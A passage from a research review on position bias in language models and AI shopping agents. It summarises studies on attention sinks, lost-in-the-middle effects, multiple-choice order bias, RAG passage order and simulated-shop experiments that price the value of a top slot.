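The link between attention and the use of documents goes back to *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot model, questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. Averaged over all layers, the model's attention was higher for documents at both ends than for those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. Relevance also mattered, since the document in tenth place received more attention when it contained the answer than when it was a random one.

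Hsieh and colleagues used 100 questions to test whether a document's position and relevance affect attention separately. If they do, and one document gets more attention in slot 1 than in slot 8, another document should too. This held for 83% of the comparisons. If document A gets more attention than document B in one slot, it should also get more in another, which held for 72%. Chance would give about 50% in both cases. The researchers concluded that attention is roughly the sum of a relevance term and a position term, and they used this to design a correction for position bias.

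Attention also predicted what the model wrote. The test used 712 cases in which Vicuna answered wrongly when the answer was in the middle. In 526 of them (74%), the document that most resembled Vicuna's reply was among the half that received more attention. The sample contains only failures, so it probably overstates the link. The result also can't show that attention caused the errors, or whether Vicuna's position term came from its architecture or its training.

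### Attention sinks and primacy

The strongest position effect in attention is usually at the first token. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, looked for attention sinks by averaging the attention that a token receives from itself and every later token, with a threshold of 0.8. If every token in a 66-token input attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's average would be only about 0.07.

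There is good evidence that sinks come from the architecture. Wu and colleagues found them in small networks even when neither the training data nor the test data favoured any position. The location of the sinks depended on the mask. They formed on the first token under a causal mask, and on every token in an opening block when the mask let all tokens attend to that block. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that replaced softmax, the exponential formula for attention weights, with a function that can set a weight to exactly zero. This weakened the sinks, as expected if sinks arise because softmax gives every permitted token some weight.

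But an attention sink is not the same as a preference for the first option. In a shopping prompt, the first token usually belongs to the instructions, perhaps thousands of tokens before the first product, and it may carry almost no meaning.

The link to primacy comes from an intervention by Salvatore and colleagues. They trained models on two memory tasks with lists of 64 words: free recall, where the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, and running span, where it had to repeat only the last few words. They then disrupted the attention layers that contained strong sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, while running span showed no significant change. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape.

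Disrupting a whole layer may also impair its other useful functions. As a check, the researchers disrupted attention to other positions, which harmed recall only nearby, whereas disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall along the whole list. The sink therefore seems to support recall in general, especially of early words. The effect was weaker in the largest model, Llama-3.2 1B, which lost accuracy only near the start of the list in the combined task.

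### Can the training task produce the U-shape?

Salvatore and colleagues designed these tasks to test the broader claim that models develop the lost-in-the-middle pattern by adapting to what they must retrieve during training. Some text requires information from anywhere in the input, while other text depends mostly on what came just before. A model trained on both might learn to favour the beginning and end of the input.

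They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists. In running span, the number of words to repeat varied at random from one to seven, so the word in place *k* from the end was part of the answer with probability

$$\frac{8-k}{7}, \qquad 1 \le k \le 7$$

The last word was always needed, the seventh from last was needed in one trial out of seven, and earlier words were never needed. As expected, the models recalled later words better.

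In free recall, the models remembered nearly every word, so accuracy was almost the same along the list, but they tended to start with the first word and work forwards. The training answers were in random order, so they didn't favour starting with the first word. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled the middle of the list less well than the ends. Llama still recalled almost everything, but now tended to start from either end.

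The researchers repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary text prediction. The model saw a list of 64 symbols, then a short run from that list followed by blanks, and had to fill in what came next. Accuracy was near its maximum both when the blanks came evenly from the whole list and when they came mostly from the end. Mixing the two kinds of trial again produced a U-shape, though only a slight one in Llama.

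These results support the claim for recency, because the running-span task rewarded remembering late words and the models learned to do so. But models trained on data that favoured no position still started with the first word, which suggests that primacy comes from something in the models themselves. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge this and tested two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, also started with the first word. T5, whose encoder lets every input token attend to every other, was about equally likely to start at any position.

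Reading from left to right is therefore a likely cause of primacy, and it doesn't require a causal mask, since the recurrent network reads this way without one. However, comparing T5 with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction, because besides having a different mask, T5 has a separate encoder for the input and represents position differently.

The free-recall result also bears on Chowdhury's argument that ordinary training can't easily repair models' weakness in the middle of the input, because models trained on a task that required every word learned to recall the middle almost perfectly. A list of 64 words is very short compared with an agent's prompt, but there is some evidence from longer inputs. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the language model Hunyuan-A13B through extra training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000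 to 64,000 tokens, the model was at first particularly bad at predicting answers that depended on a passage 30–80% of the way through, but more training substantially reduced this weakness.

### Reordering the training data

Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find one matching item among eight, and varied the mask, the positional encoding and the training data separately. In the training data for some runs the match was always first, and in others it was always in the middle, always last, or at either end. Networks with a positional encoding learned whichever bias the data contained, with or without a causal mask. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding could learn a preference only for the start. So the mask alone pushes towards early items, but a network that also has a positional encoding can learn a different preference from its data.

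Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, ran a similar experiment with eight pretrained models, fine-tuning each as a dense retriever. A dense retriever is a search system that turns the query and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. It may determine which pages an agent sees. Position here means where the relevant passage appears within a document, not where the document appears in a list.

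The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that could be answered from only one third. They kept a question only if three other models agreed on the right third. They then built four training sets of about 40,900 examples, with the same mix of document lengths. In each of three sets, all the answers came from a single third, while the fourth set was balanced.

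All eight models came to favour the part of the document that their training data emphasised. For example, when the evidence was near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 out of 1 after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on ends. When the evidence came late, it scored 0.41 and 0.70 respectively. The table shows how far each model's score fell between its best and worst positions on a test that varied where the answer appeared.

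| Model | Causal mask | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | 28.1% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 13.6% |
| ModernBERT-large | No | 34.8% | 16.6% | 33.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-2-medium | Yes | 59.2% | 23.3% | 43.1% | 8.0% |
| TinyLlama, no positional encoding | Yes | 56.1% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 39.5% | 28.3% | 40.9% | 6.8% |

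Yu and colleagues report that balanced data reduced this gap by 56–87% across their tests, compared with the worst of the three skewed sets. Compared with the least harmful skewed set, the reduction on the test in the table ranges from 39% to 76% across the eight models. Neither figure measures how much balancing would help a retriever trained on ordinary data, whose skew may be milder. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because the direction was the same with and without a causal mask.

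Important information does appear to come early in ordinary data. News stories put the main facts first, in what journalists call the inverted pyramid. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports that Coelho and colleagues blamed this structure, together with the training method, for retrievers' preference for the openings of documents. According to *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), their 2024 study found that the bias began when the models learned to match related texts. It grew when they were trained further on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions whose answers tend to come early in the document.

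Benchmarks can reward the same bias. On three standard retrieval tests, the models that Yu and colleagues trained on data favoring beginnings averaged 0.393, compared with 0.345 for those trained on balanced data. They scored higher on the two tests where the evidence usually comes early and lower on the third. A developer choosing between them by average score would therefore pick the more biased model.

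A language model could plausibly learn to prefer the first product in the same way, from buying guides and search results that put the best item at the top. The retriever experiments don't test this, because they deal with learning that a document's opening summarises the rest, which is different from learning that the first of ten rival products is the best.

### Preference training, languages and model families

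After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models and argues that tuning could pass this bias to the language model.

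Even a small bias in the reward could matter. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this training gives each answer *y* a probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward. If picking the first of two equally good products earns 0.05 more than picking the second, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds shift by 0.5. A model that chose the first product half the time would then choose it 62% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Whether tuning does this in practice is a separate question, which calls for testing the same model on the same shuffled lists before and after tuning. The reward model may also have got its bias from the language model that developers built it from, in which case the bias was there before the preference data.

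Differences between models are further evidence against a purely architectural explanation, though they are hard to interpret. Phi-2 and Llama-3 both use a causal mask and rotary encoding, but Rahimi and colleagues found early primacy in Llama-3 and very little in Phi-2. The two models also differ in size and training data, and either could be responsible. Rahimi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of multilingual models by Menschikov and colleagues, which describes position effects specific to a model and to a language. A difference between languages within one model is stronger evidence, because the architecture is the same. It could still come partly from how the model splits text into tokens, since the same product list may take many more tokens in one language than in another.

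### How far "architectural" is the right word

A transformer's architecture gives it an initial position bias. Untrained transformers treat positions unequally, the location of attention sinks depends on the mask, and models trained on data without any position bias still tend to favour the start. But architecture alone doesn't determine a finished model's bias, because the same architecture can favour the beginning, the middle or the end after different training. A causal mask isn't necessary for primacy either, since Yu and colleagues cite studies that found it in retrievers without one. A developer could therefore change or reverse an agent's position bias by retraining the model without changing its architecture.

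No one yet knows how much architecture and training each contribute to an agent's choice between staplers. Researchers could test this by training four language models from scratch, two on ordinary web text and two on the same text with the items in every ranked list shuffled. Within each pair, one model would use a causal mask, and the other a mask that lets all the tokens in the prompt attend to one another. The researchers would then show all four models closely matched products in counterbalanced order and estimate the position term in log-odds.

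The preference for the first product came from the data if shuffling the training lists removed it, and from the architecture if changing the mask did. It might also need both, in which case either change alone would remove it. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but Llama's near-perfect recall suggests that the answer may change with size. Fine-tuning an existing model on shuffled lists would be cheaper still, but it could show only whether new data can remove the bias, not where the bias came from.

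## Experiments on bare lists: answers, documents and candidates

A bare-list experiment puts a question and several options in one prompt and changes only the order of the options. This measures how much order changes a model's answers, which the theories of influence don't specify. It can't show whether an order effect comes from architecture or training.

### Two early findings

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) described the "lost in the middle" pattern in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave a model each one along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others looked relevant because they were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain the answer. The researchers varied where the passage with the answer appeared in the list.

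Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, it could drop by more than 20% when that passage was elsewhere. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only that passage and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 passages and the one containing the answer in the worst place, it scored lower than it did with none.

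The other passages normally appeared in order of relevance, and the model might have treated that order as evidence. To check, Liu and colleagues shuffled them and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but the results followed the same trend. Models without instruction tuning also had a U-shaped curve, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied much shorter lists, the answer options of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was option A and 41.2% when every correct answer was option D. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was C and worst when it was D, while a chat version of Falcon-40B did best when it was D.

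These results could reflect a preference for a letter or for a place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that "B" could stand beside any option. Then they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. They measured bias by calculating the model's accuracy when each option was the correct one and taking the standard deviation of those scores, which would be close to zero for an unbiased model. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 5.5 with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so most of its bias came from the letters rather than the options' places in the list.

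Position bias was less regular. Without the letters, it was slight in LLaMA-13B but still strong in LLaMA-30B, although the two models had the same training data. In some Llama 2 models, the total bias rose slightly when the letters were removed, which suggests that label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other out.

Removing the letters also changed the task. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters, which may explain some of the drop in bias. *Look at the Text* (2024) raises a related concern that tests of this kind read only the first token of the answer. An agent acts on its written answer, which in instruction-tuned models may be less sensitive to order than the first token.

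Later studies still don't separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but its test couldn't show whether the letter or the position was the cause.

### The same tests on newer models

Li and colleagues ran a new version of the document test. Each question came with 20 documents, and the right one was in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth place. They used 500 questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The models ranged from Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

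Most of these models still show the middle penalty, but it is small. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points. The multiple-choice columns are for English.

| Model | 20 documents, English | 20 documents, average of four languages | Multiple choice, direct answer | Multiple choice, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
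| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. The gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so chance alone would usually put it above zero. The U-shape that recurs across models is therefore better evidence of a penalty than any one small gap.

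These gaps are smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop of more than 20%. Newer models have probably improved, but the test was also easier. Li and colleagues filled the list with documents drawn at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues used passages that resembled the right one. Running GPT-5.2 on the original passages would show how much of the difference comes from better models.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less position bias. But most of the improvement in the document test comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap across the four languages as Qwen3-8B. Letting a model reason at length before answering had a more consistent effect, with both DeepSeek models giving more even results across positions in their "thinking" mode. In about two thirds of the 65 questions the researchers examined where thinking helped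 V3.2, the model had become better at comparing conflicting documents or identifying the relevant one.

The multiple-choice results depend heavily on the prompt. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from "(A)" to "(B)". Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's accuracy gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. But adding five examples with reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.2's gap, to 8.1 points.

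The gap also varied with language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Each test used more than 1,400 questions, so chance can't explain differences this large. A model's result in English is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a list in another language.

### When misleading documents have positions too

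Both document tests tracked only the right document, but a real search also returns misleading documents, which can benefit from a good position in the same way. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

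The first experiment used controlled lists of five passages. With one right passage among four harmless ones, Qwen's accuracy was 82.7% when the right passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. The next experiment replaced the right passage with a strongly misleading one and measured how often Qwen answered instead of declining. Qwen answered 36–44% of the time when the misleading passage was at either end and 28–34% when it was in between, so the positions that raised accuracy with a right passage also gave a misleading one more influence.

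Next they gave the models the top five passages from a real search. They kept the search engine's order, reversed it, shuffled it, or arranged the passages to suit the model's known position bias. Across these arrangements, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 74.3% to 75.5%. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling. With ten passages they found one exception, which they treat as an isolated case.

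Their explanation is that search engines rank both correct and misleading passages highly because both look relevant. With the main search methods they tested, more than 60% of questions had at least one strongly misleading passage in the top ten. Moving the top results into favoured slots therefore helps misleading passages as well as correct ones.

This is a good reason not to expect much from clever reordering, but order could still have a large effect on what a model picks. Average accuracy can stay level while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If the passages were listings from rival sellers, a new order could move sales from one seller to another without changing the share of good purchases.

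### Choices with no right answer

When an agent has to choose between two decent staplers, there is no correct answer. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, came nearer to this situation by asking models which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third. They drew the sets at random, so an unbiased model should pick the first-listed one half the time.

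Their main experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero. In the first, GPT-4 chose the first-listed set in 63.21% of 5,447 valid answers. The second used single words instead of sets, and GPT-4 chose the first word 64.29% of the time over 64,800 trials, of which 64,311 gave a valid answer. These figures describe only this version of GPT-4, although a Columbia Business School press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), attributes them to "A.I. tools" in general. In repeats of the first experiment, Llama 3.1 chose the first set 58.14% of the time and the older GPT-3 chose it 53.16% of the time.

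Brucks and Toubia also varied the labels independently of the order. Half the prompts labelled the reference set A and the two candidates B and C. The other half used #, % and * instead. The last two columns below are approximate log-odds, calculated from the published averages with the half-sum and half-difference method from the earlier stapler example.

| Labels of the two candidates | First-listed chosen | "B" or "%" chosen | Label effect | Order effect |
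|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 53.55% | 74.27% | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| % and * | 73.35% | 54.16% | 0.21 | 1.02 |

The same averages imply that if a tester had always listed B before C, as most people would, GPT-4 would have chosen the first option about 78% of the time, mostly because of its letter. If the tester had always listed % before *, GPT-4 would also have chosen the first option about 78% of the time, but mostly because of its position. With a fixed layout, the tester couldn't have known whether the letter or symbol, or the position, was mainly responsible.

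The result also complicates the earlier finding that removing labels reduces bias, because GPT-4 showed a much stronger order effect when its labels were weaker. The difference may be due to the task, since a multiple-choice question has a correct answer that can guide a model when the letters are gone, while two random sets of countries give it very little basis for choosing. But symbols are still labels, and their effect varies between models. Llama 3.1 preferred "%" to "*" about as strongly as it preferred "B" to "C".

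GPT-4 chose the first set 70.36% of the time when asked which set was closer, and 56.37% of the time when asked which was farther away. If order had only made the first set seem closer, GPT-4 would have chosen the second set more often than the first when asked which was farther away. Part of the effect must therefore be a tendency to choose the first option, whatever the question.

In the single-word experiment, some prompts stated that the order and labels were random. GPT-4 still chose the first option 63.82% of the time, compared with 65.00% when the prompt stated that the user had chosen the order and labels. GPT-4 was apparently not treating order as a sign of quality, though it may have failed to use the information. Either statement made Llama 3.1 favour the second option.

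### Good options, bad options and the middle of three

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) asked models to choose the stronger of two job candidates, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. It sorted the résumés and the colours into four quality tiers and compared options only within a tier. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at a temperature of 1.

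| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

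Every model favoured the first option when the options came from the top quality tier and the second when they came from the bottom tier. The switch came at a different quality level in each model, and sometimes at a different level for résumés than for colours.

Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first résumé in two of the four quality tiers and the second in the other two. Averaged across the tiers, it chose the first résumé 43% of the time, so a study that ignored quality would find only a mild recency effect. Two studies of the same model could therefore report opposite biases because one used better options than the other.

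Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a baseline learned from its training data, then overrates options above the baseline and underrates those below it. This alone doesn't explain why the first option should be affected more than the second. One possible reason, based on the theories of influence, is that the first résumé has more influence, which would magnify its weaknesses as well as its strengths. The study didn't test either idea.

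Neither idea easily explains the results with three options. In the lower three résumé tiers, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle candidate 82–92% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 69% of the time in the bottom tier. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle, and in the second colour tier it picked the middle option only 10% of the time. A preference for the middle of three isn't directly comparable to "lost in the middle", though it looks like the opposite, because the distances differ so much. The middle of three colour names is only a few tokens from either end, while the tenth of 20 documents may be more than a thousand tokens from both.

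The researchers picked pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer one option, so the percentages describe close contests, not typical pairs of job applicants. At a temperature of zero, the three main models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier. That would be harmless if the two colours were exactly tied, since the model has to choose one somehow.

To find out whether the models preferred either option in a pair, Yin and colleagues ran each pair 600 times at a temperature of 1, half in each order. The models had a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. The researchers call such a preference fragile because the order of the options can override it.

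Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time overall, but it chose whichever colour came second about 80% of the time. These figures imply that being Pale Linen adds roughly 1.0 to a colour's log-odds of being chosen, and coming second adds roughly 1.7. Because the effect of position is larger, Oyster is the likelier choice whenever it comes second, and at a temperature of zero Haiku always picks it.

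Yin and colleagues describe this as choosing an inferior option, which is fair if "inferior" means less preferred by the model. No outside judge rated the colours, and many of the preferences were as slight as 55% to 45%, so a user would lose very little in those cases. A job applicant who is always listed in a position the model disfavours could lose much more.

### What makes order matter more

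Order effects are clearest when the options are nearly tied. In the résumé test, they were weaker where a model had another strong preference, even an irrational one. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. Yin and colleagues think such name preferences explain why, in groups of three, its order effects were smaller for résumés than for colours. Gender had much less effect than order. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both had the same gender.

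Prior knowledge has a similar effect. In one of the tests that Cuconasu and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B could answer 92.2% of the questions without reading any passages, so the order of the passages could change few of its answers. On a test about obscure subjects, the smaller models knew far fewer of the answers and were more sensitive to the position of the right passage. An agent comparing unfamiliar products may also be more sensitive to their order.

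The evidence on list length is more mixed. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score with 20 and 30 passages fell below the score it got without documents, but Cuconasu and colleagues found that order had little effect with five or ten. Yin and colleagues also tried lists of four colours and still found strong position preferences, though they tested only one set of colours per model.

Length in tokens may matter separately from the number of options. *HELMET* (2024) placed a fact at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. So a U-shape among short passages may become a recency effect when each option is a long document. None of these studies held total length fixed while changing the number of options, so the effects of length and number can't be separated from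 their results.

The pattern of bias also depends on the task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models generally did best on multiple-choice questions when the correct option came first, and on lists of documents when the relevant document was at either end. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which the model had to find a code in a list of up to 300 and return the value next to it. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the code appeared, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was again worst when it was in the middle. Putting the request both before and after the list made the models nearly perfect at finding codes but barely changed the pattern for document questions. When the request comes first, a model can look for the code as it processes the list, but a document question also requires it to judge which of several plausible passages contains the answer.

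Asking a model to explain its choice can also reduce the bias. When Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-4 for a reason, it picked the first set 58.28% of the time instead of 67.87%. But the same request made GPT-3 favour the first set more.

### From a bare list to an agent

The newest models haven't yet been tested on the most relevant task, which is choosing between similarly good options when there is no right answer. The tests of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 all have right answers, so the small gaps they found are weak evidence about near-ties. The tests without right answers mostly used small or older models. The main exception, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the second of two harsh colours 98% of the time, so there is no good reason to assume that more capable models are free of order bias.

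The answer format may also exaggerate the effect of order. Yin and colleagues told the models to give only a name or a colour, whereas an agent often writes notes before it chooses. Thinking made answers depend less on position in the document test, but there it helped the model find a right answer. When two staplers are equally good, there is no right answer to find. A model might reason its way to a stable preference, or it might write a justification for the stapler it read first.

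An agent can also take steps that these tests rule out, such as searching again, opening a page for more detail or asking the user which feature matters most. Any of these could break a tie that order would otherwise decide. But the agent's own search may miss a good option, and tests on bare lists can't detect this because the experimenter chooses what goes on the list.

Finally, these experiments can't measure what a position is worth in money, because the options have no prices to vary. A candidate's place in a list may raise the chance of selection from 20% to 80%, but the experiments can't show whether a £1 discount would cancel that advantage or whether it would take £20.

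## Experiments in simulated shops

Products in a simulated shop have prices, so an experimenter can calculate how much a seller could raise a product's price before the increase outweighed the benefit of a better slot. Allouah and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in their mock shop, ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator).

### Eight products on a page

Each screenshot showed two rows of four products from one category, such as staplers, mouse pads or toothpaste, and the agent bought one by calling an "add to cart" function. Each model was given 500 pages for each of eight categories, or 4,000 choices in total. The analysis included between 3,756 and 3,953 of these, depending on the model.

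Every page showed the products in a new random order and with altered listings. Most prices moved by less than about a third. A product with 4.5 stars could drop to 4.1 or rise to 4.9, and the number of reviews could easily double or halve. One to four products got a "Sponsored" tag, one got an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform, and one got a low-stock warning.

The conditional logit gave these estimates for August 2025. The bottom row and the rightmost column are the zero points.

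| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 (left) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the right half of the page.

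These coefficients predict what each model would do with eight identical products. Claude would choose from the top row with probability

$$\frac{e^{1.224}}{1 + e^{1.224}} = 0.77$$

The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini. The 77% figure is a prediction for a page of identical products, not a count of purchases. The experiment didn't include any such pages.

The column matters too. On such a page, Claude would pick the top-left product 11.5% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected if position had no effect, and the product to its right 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time. Both models prefer the top row, but a seller who paid for the first place on the page would gain much more with GPT-4.1 than with Claude.

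### What the top row is worth

To convert a slot's advantage into money, imagine that a seller moves a product from the bottom row to the top and raises its price until the agent is exactly as likely to buy it as before. If the seller multiplies the price by $\lambda$, the two changes cancel when

$$\beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{row}}}{-\beta_{\text{price}}}\right)$$

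For Claude Sonnet 4, this is exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13, so moving a product to the top row would let the seller raise its price by 113% without losing sales. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini, which had a weaker preference for the top row and reacted more strongly to price.

For comparison, the "Overall Pick" badge was worth 92% of the price to Claude, 65% to GPT-4.1 and 138% to Gemini. Being in the top row had about the same effect on Claude's choices as an extra quarter of a star in the product's rating.

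The 113% figure has a 95% range of roughly 94% to 133% if the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated. A bigger concern than sampling error is that only about one listing in a hundred cost at least twice its original price. The figure therefore relies on the assumption that each further price increase of a given percentage lowers a listing's log-odds of being chosen by the same amount. If Claude reacts more sharply to a price that looks far too high for a stapler, the top row is worth less than 113%.

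The same estimates show roughly how much order mattered compared with everything else on the page. Multiplying each coefficient by the spread of the random changes shows how much each feature typically moved a product's utility. The table gives these effects as standard deviations in log-odds, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
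| Position | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Price | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Rating, for a 4.5-star product | 1.13 | 1.92 | 1.24 |

A product's position mattered more than its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, less than its price for Gemini, and less than its rating for all three. A wider range of prices would have made price look more important, so this ranking holds only for pages where products vary about as much as they did here. The ranking also leaves out each product's fixed appeal, such as its brand.

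A later economic model of platforms and sellers, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), gives order much more weight than this. It gives top positions an advantage of 1.30, while quality and price together vary by only about 0.15. The paper justifies this with a 77:23 split in favour of top positions, which it takes to imply that position effects are eight to ten times larger than the variation from quality and price. But the split implies a position effect of only about 1.2 and contains no information about the effect of price, which for Claude was more than half as large as the effect of position.

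### The same products in a text list

A platform can offer agents a headless interface, a feed of structured product data that they read directly instead of looking at web pages. To test whether the position effects came from reading screenshots, Allouah and colleagues gave the models the same kind of randomized products in a numbered text list without images.

The effects of position persisted. Compared with the last of the eight places, first place had a coefficient of 2.010 for Claude and 1.078 for GPT-4.1. Gemini's highest coefficient was 0.677, for third place. Its other places didn't differ significantly from the last, although Gemini had only 100 trials per category here and the other models had 500.

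The format did change how position affected Claude's choices. In the list, a product's appeal to Claude fell almost steadily from the first place to the last. With eight identical products, Claude would choose the first one in the list 30% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the one at the top left of the web page. A result about "the first product" on a page therefore doesn't carry over to a list, even for the same model.

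The text list also made Claude more sensitive to price, with a coefficient of −2.575, but being listed first rather than last was still worth 118% of the price. For GPT-4.1, it was worth 58%.

Allouah and colleagues later tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that position effects also differed between these models, so the best position for a product still depended on which agent was shopping. Agents had become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but strong position biases remained. This fits the earlier finding that high accuracy on questions with a right answer is weak evidence about how a model chooses between nearly equal options.

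### Asking the agent to ignore position

To reduce the bias, Allouah and colleagues told the agent in the prompt not to be influenced by a product's position. They also listed what it should consider instead, such as the price and ratings, and had it explain in writing how each product performed before it chose.

This had little effect. Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 and GPT-4.1's from 1.076 to 0.977. The researchers call both changes insignificant, though Claude's drop is more than three times its standard error. Gemini's coefficient fell from 0.659 to 0.420.

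A third version of the prompt added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the value of a place in the top row under each prompt, as a percentage of the product's price. The figures for September and for the later prompts come from applying the formula above to the published coefficients.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, August 2025 | +113% | +91% | +17% |
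| Standard, September 2025 | +105% | +97% | +40% |
| Ignore position | +80% | +75% | +23% |
| Ignore position; user is price sensitive | +11% | +7% | −3% |

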